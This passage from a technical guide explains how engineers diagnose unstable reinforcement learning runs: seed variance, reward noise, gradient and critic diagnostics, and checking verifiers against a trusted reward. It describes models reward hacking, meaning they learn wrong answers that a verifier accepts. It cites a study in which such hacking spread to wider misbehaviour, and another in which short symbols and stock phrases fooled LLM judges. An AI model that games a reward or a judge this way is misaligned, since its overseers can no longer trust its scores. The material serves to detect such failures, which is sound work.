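Rajan cites evidence of a more serious effect, in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments leads to wider misbehaviour. The evidence includes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which shows that one flawed reward can affect behaviour far outside the task. The study does not show how often this happens or whether every false positive carries the same risk. The wrong programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* looked like honest attempts that happened to pass. The paper suggests that they lacked the element of cheating that led to wider misbehaviour, but it does not test this.

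## Diagnosing an unstable run

Deep reinforcement learning is often unstable even when every reward is exact, so an engineer who sees a jagged learning curve or a late collapse has to consider other causes before concluding that the rewards are wrong.

### Instability with correct rewards

Runs of the same code can differ widely by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves clearly differed, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.16 per cent for such a large gap. Since only the seeds differed, such a small probability suggests that the test's assumptions don't suit learning curves.

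*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports a review in which every deep reinforcement learning paper used five seeds or fewer, and some papers averaged only their best runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) repeatedly drew smaller samples from 100 runs and found that median scores were still quite uncertain with 50 runs. It recommends confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and varies much less than the median.

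How many seeds an engineer needs depends on how much the runs vary. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of failed language-model runs subtitled *What Broke & Why*, uses the standard formula

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs of each version, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference that the experiment should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each version and a 2-point difference takes 98. But *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one. These are rough estimates, because each comes from only three seeds.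 With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs of each version would detect a 2-point difference with the same 80 per cent chance.

Close agreement between seeds doesn't rule out a reward problem either, as Everitt and colleagues' experiment with a corrupt tile showed.

Some policies are unstable because a tiny change in their parameters causes a large change in behaviour. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, using simulated robots with deterministic physics and rewards. They saved 600 policies during training, applied 1,000 different updates separately to each, and measured the return after every update. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their return varied across updates. For some policies, up to about 10 per cent of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. The failing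 robots usually moved like the successful ones until one misstep made them fall or get stuck.

An engineer can test for this with the same procedure, applying many alternative updates to one saved policy and scoring the results with a trusted reward. If the updates come from noisy rewards, the spread in scores combines both causes. Whether a remedy works also depends on the task. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) penalised predicted returns with extreme tails, which cut the standard deviation after an update from 799 to 196 on Walker2D but raised it from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah.

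In the worst case, the return can change so irregularly with the policy's parameters that its gradient doesn't exist (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023, *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*). Collecting more episodes, the usual remedy for zero-mean noise, can't fix this.

Poorly chosen settings and software faults can also be mistaken for bad rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a high learning rate as a possible cause of sudden policy changes, and missing end-of-episode markers as one of exploding value errors. In one of Verma's runs, a length limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words) cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, about 3 per cent were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. Reading a few raw outputs beside their rewards can catch faults like this in minutes.

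### Scoring the same behaviour repeatedly

The easiest way to check the reward channel is to save some outputs and score each one ten or twenty times. Each output is fixed, so any spread in its scores comes from the channel. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average scores of different answers have a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances are 0.04 and 0.16, so noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in individual scores.

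With a robot, the engineer has to rescore a recorded episode, because repeating the actions would add random variation from sources such as slipping wheels. But rescoring a recorded image won't reveal any noise the camera added when it took the picture.

Repeated scoring also can't reveal a consistent error. Write one reading of a behaviour $x$ as

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(x)$ is the true reward, $b(x)$ is the error that the channel makes every time it scores $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. Averaging many readings gives $r(x) + b(x)$, and nothing in that total shows how much of it is error. The spread of the readings depends only on $\varepsilon$. For example, the mathematics checker that accepts any number within 0.01 per cent of the key will accept 20,001 instead of 20,000 every time. Its scores have no spread, and neither would those of a perfect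 checker.

To find $b(x)$, the engineer has to compare the reward channel with a different grader or test the channel on answers already known to be right or wrong. Xin's rewritten answers exposed consistent errors because the rewriting changed the form of the answers but not their meaning.

### Comparing gradients between batches

Noisy scores may not matter if each training batch is large enough to average them out. To check this, an engineer can freeze the policy, collect pairs of independent batches, and calculate a gradient from each. Call the two gradients $g$ and $h$. Each is the true gradient $\mu$ plus an independent error, so

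$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle g,h\rangle = \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \text{Var}(g)$$

*Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) uses the average inner product to estimate the signal. If that average is 1 and the average squared length is 5, the variance is 4 and the signal-to-noise ratio is one quarter. Batches four times as large would raise the ratio to 1.

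This ratio includes every source of scatter. To isolate the reward channel, the engineer can score one batch of behaviour twice and compare the two gradients. If they nearly match while gradients from separate batches disagree, most of the scatter comes from the sampled behaviour, and a more precise reward would not help much.

The estimates need a lot of data. *GradAlign* (2026) twice measured how closely gradients from different mathematics problems aligned. The two sets of measurements correlated at only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, and at 0.79 with 512. Han and Yang also warn that estimates from a modest number of episodes can give a false picture of training. In GRPO, if the rewards within each group are identical across a whole batch, the batch's gradient is zero and has no direction. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) counts the alignment of such a batch with the true gradient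 as zero. Leaving these batches out would make the updates look more reliable than they are.

The ratio can be low near the best policy even when every reward is correct. It can also be high when the rewards are wrong. For example, if writing "python" always earns a reward, different batches may produce similar gradients that make the model write it more often.

### What the critic can predict

For PPO and other methods with a critic, engineers usually track *explained variance*, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

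$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R-V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the return and $V$ is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Negative values mean that the critic's predictions add more variance than they remove. The formula ignores constant errors, so a critic that overvalues every state by 5 can still score 1.

Reward noise limits how high the critic's explained variance can go. If fresh noise makes up 40 per cent of the variance in returns, even the best possible critic reaches only 0.6. An engineer who sees a low value should therefore check the noise by rescoring the same trajectories before trying to improve the critic.

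Negative explained variance is a useful warning. *EVPO* (2026) reports that performance on a box-pushing puzzle got steadily worse as the critic became noisier. Training collapsed at the highest noise level, where explained variance was far below zero.

A high explained variance is much less informative than a low one, because a critic can accurately predict the low returns of a failing policy and can also learn to predict a corrupt reward. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance was above 0.95 late in PPO runs whose reward had already collapsed. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports a method whose explained variance stayed positive while its performance on search tasks declined.

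### A trusted reward beside the training reward

To detect a consistently wrong reward, an engineer needs a second, more reliable score, such as human review. At regular intervals, the engineer uses it to rescore some of the training outputs. Using the same outputs matters because a gap between scores on different questions might only reflect a difference in difficulty.

In a run Verma describes, comparing the training reward with test accuracy would have given an early warning. The model answered questions with a search tool, and its reward added points for correctness to points for good search behaviour, such as using the retrieved text. The model could earn the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while the training reward held at about 0.50. Training collapsed at step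 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the next run collapsed at step 1,416.

A small test could have missed that drop. The 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy would be about 12 points either way with 100 independent questions at each checkpoint, and about 5 points with 500. Using the same questions at each checkpoint usually narrows the interval.

The trusted reward may also share a flaw with the training reward, as when OpenAI tested GPT-4o by asking whether users liked it. A different kind of grader is less likely to make the same mistakes.

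### Error rates early and late

If the two rewards diverge, the engineer can measure the verifier's false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs. One way is to label 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs by hand, then weight each group by its share of all outputs. The table shows an invented example.

| Per 100 outputs | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 28.5 | 40 |
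| Wrong, accepted | 1.5 | 40 |
| Right, rejected | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong, rejected | 63 | 18 |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 69% |
| False-negative rate | 19.7% | 4.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 30 to 80 per cent, but the share that were correct rose only from 35.5 to 42 per cent. If the verifier's error rates had not changed, it would have accepted only about 35 per cent of the late outputs. The model has probably learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

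An early audit can miss an exploitable error that is still rare. If a trigger appears in 0.5 per cent of outputs, a random sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend also testing model judges with answers designed to fool them. They cite an experiment in which single symbols and stock opening phrases passed a Llama-3-70B judge 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

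### Entropy and identical rewards

Training software can log two further warning signs with almost no extra computation. One is *entropy*, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. Verma considers it the most useful early warning. In Verma's runs, a fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 meant that the model was giving nearly identical answers. Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, though other models may need a different threshold.

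Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of health. Wang and colleagues explain one reason in *RAGEN-2*. If $X$ is the question and $Z$ the model's reasoning, the entropy of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The last term measures how varied the reasoning is within one question, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the question. A model can vary its wording while giving the same generic reasoning to every question. To detect this, Wang and colleagues checked whether the model's own probabilities could identify which of 64 questions had produced a piece of reasoning. If the reasoning were purely generic, this would succeed about 1.6 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. One measure of this dependence correlated with final performance at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The two positions are compatible,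 since a sharp fall in entropy is worth investigating even though stable entropy doesn't show that the model is learning.

The other warning sign is a high share of GRPO groups in which every answer earns the same reward, since these groups provide no learning signal. In Verma's first project, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. But Verma also nearly stopped a healthy run of a 32-billion-parameter model because it earned no reward on 70 per cent of its steps, although it was learning steadily from the rest.

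It helps to count groups with all answers accepted separately from those with all answers rejected. If every answer is accepted, the model may have mastered the questions or learned to exploit the verifier, and distinguishing these cases requires a trusted reward. Random errors can also make the share of groups with identical rewards misleadingly low, because they give different rewards to equally wrong answers.

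### Reading three pairs of curves

These invented runs show how the observed and trusted rewards work together. In each run, both scores come from the same outputs.

| Step | A: observed | A: trusted | B: observed | B: trusted | C: observed | C: trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
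| 300 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

In run A, both rewards rise, but the observed one jumps about. The trusted reward is smooth, so the scatter comes from the reward channel and not from changes in behaviour. The run is learning, and averaging several readings or using larger batches should steady it. If the trusted reward jumped as well, the policy would be changing abruptly, and the engineer should check the step size or try Rahn and colleagues' test.

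Run B has no useful signal. The observed reward of about 0.1 could come entirely from false positives, since almost no answers are right. The engineer can start by submitting answers known to be right to the verifier. If it accepts them no more often than wrong ones, $J$ is close to zero and the verifier needs fixing. If it accepts most of them, the task is probably too hard and the model needs easier questions first. A software fault is also possible, such as one Verma lists in which the updates never reached the copy of the model writing the answers.

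Run C has a corrupt reward. The observed and trusted rewards rise together until step 100, then the trusted reward falls while the observed reward approaches its maximum. Larger batches would only make the model learn the wrong behaviour more reliably. The engineer should stop the run, return to the version saved at step 100, and look for what the outputs accepted by the verifier but rejected by the trusted grader have in common.

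### What to report

Results on verifier errors are hard to compare because researchers often leave out details that affect them. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, and the table summarises its main items.

| Subject | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version and settings, and the grader used for evaluation | Settings alone can change which answers pass |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates on the model's own outputs, early and late; the pattern of errors; tests with deceptive answers | The model can learn to trigger errors |
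| Training | Trusted and observed rewards; best and final versions; variation between seeds; success within one attempt and within several | The observed reward can hide a decline |
| Evaluation | Several model families; random-reward and format-reward controls; recent benchmarks | Some models improve without useful rewards |
| Data | Checked answer keys; published verdicts and code | A wrong key can teach a mistake |

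The item on model families addresses the evidence's heavy reliance on Qwen, which sometimes improves even with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen.

Verma's results show why the evaluation details matter. Two evaluations of the same saved model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma could not settle which was right. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts by about three points. Reporting only one of those figures would have made training look purely helpful or harmful. Verma recommends recording the software versions and the exact evaluation program, because a change in either can be mistaken for a change in the model.

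The protocol is a proposal based on separate findings, and Gupta and Joshi do not test whether following it catches failures sooner. Many of its items cost little, but labelling outputs by hand and running more seeds can be expensive. If the budget is tight, the trusted reward should probably come first, since a run like C can look healthy on every other measure that the training software logs.
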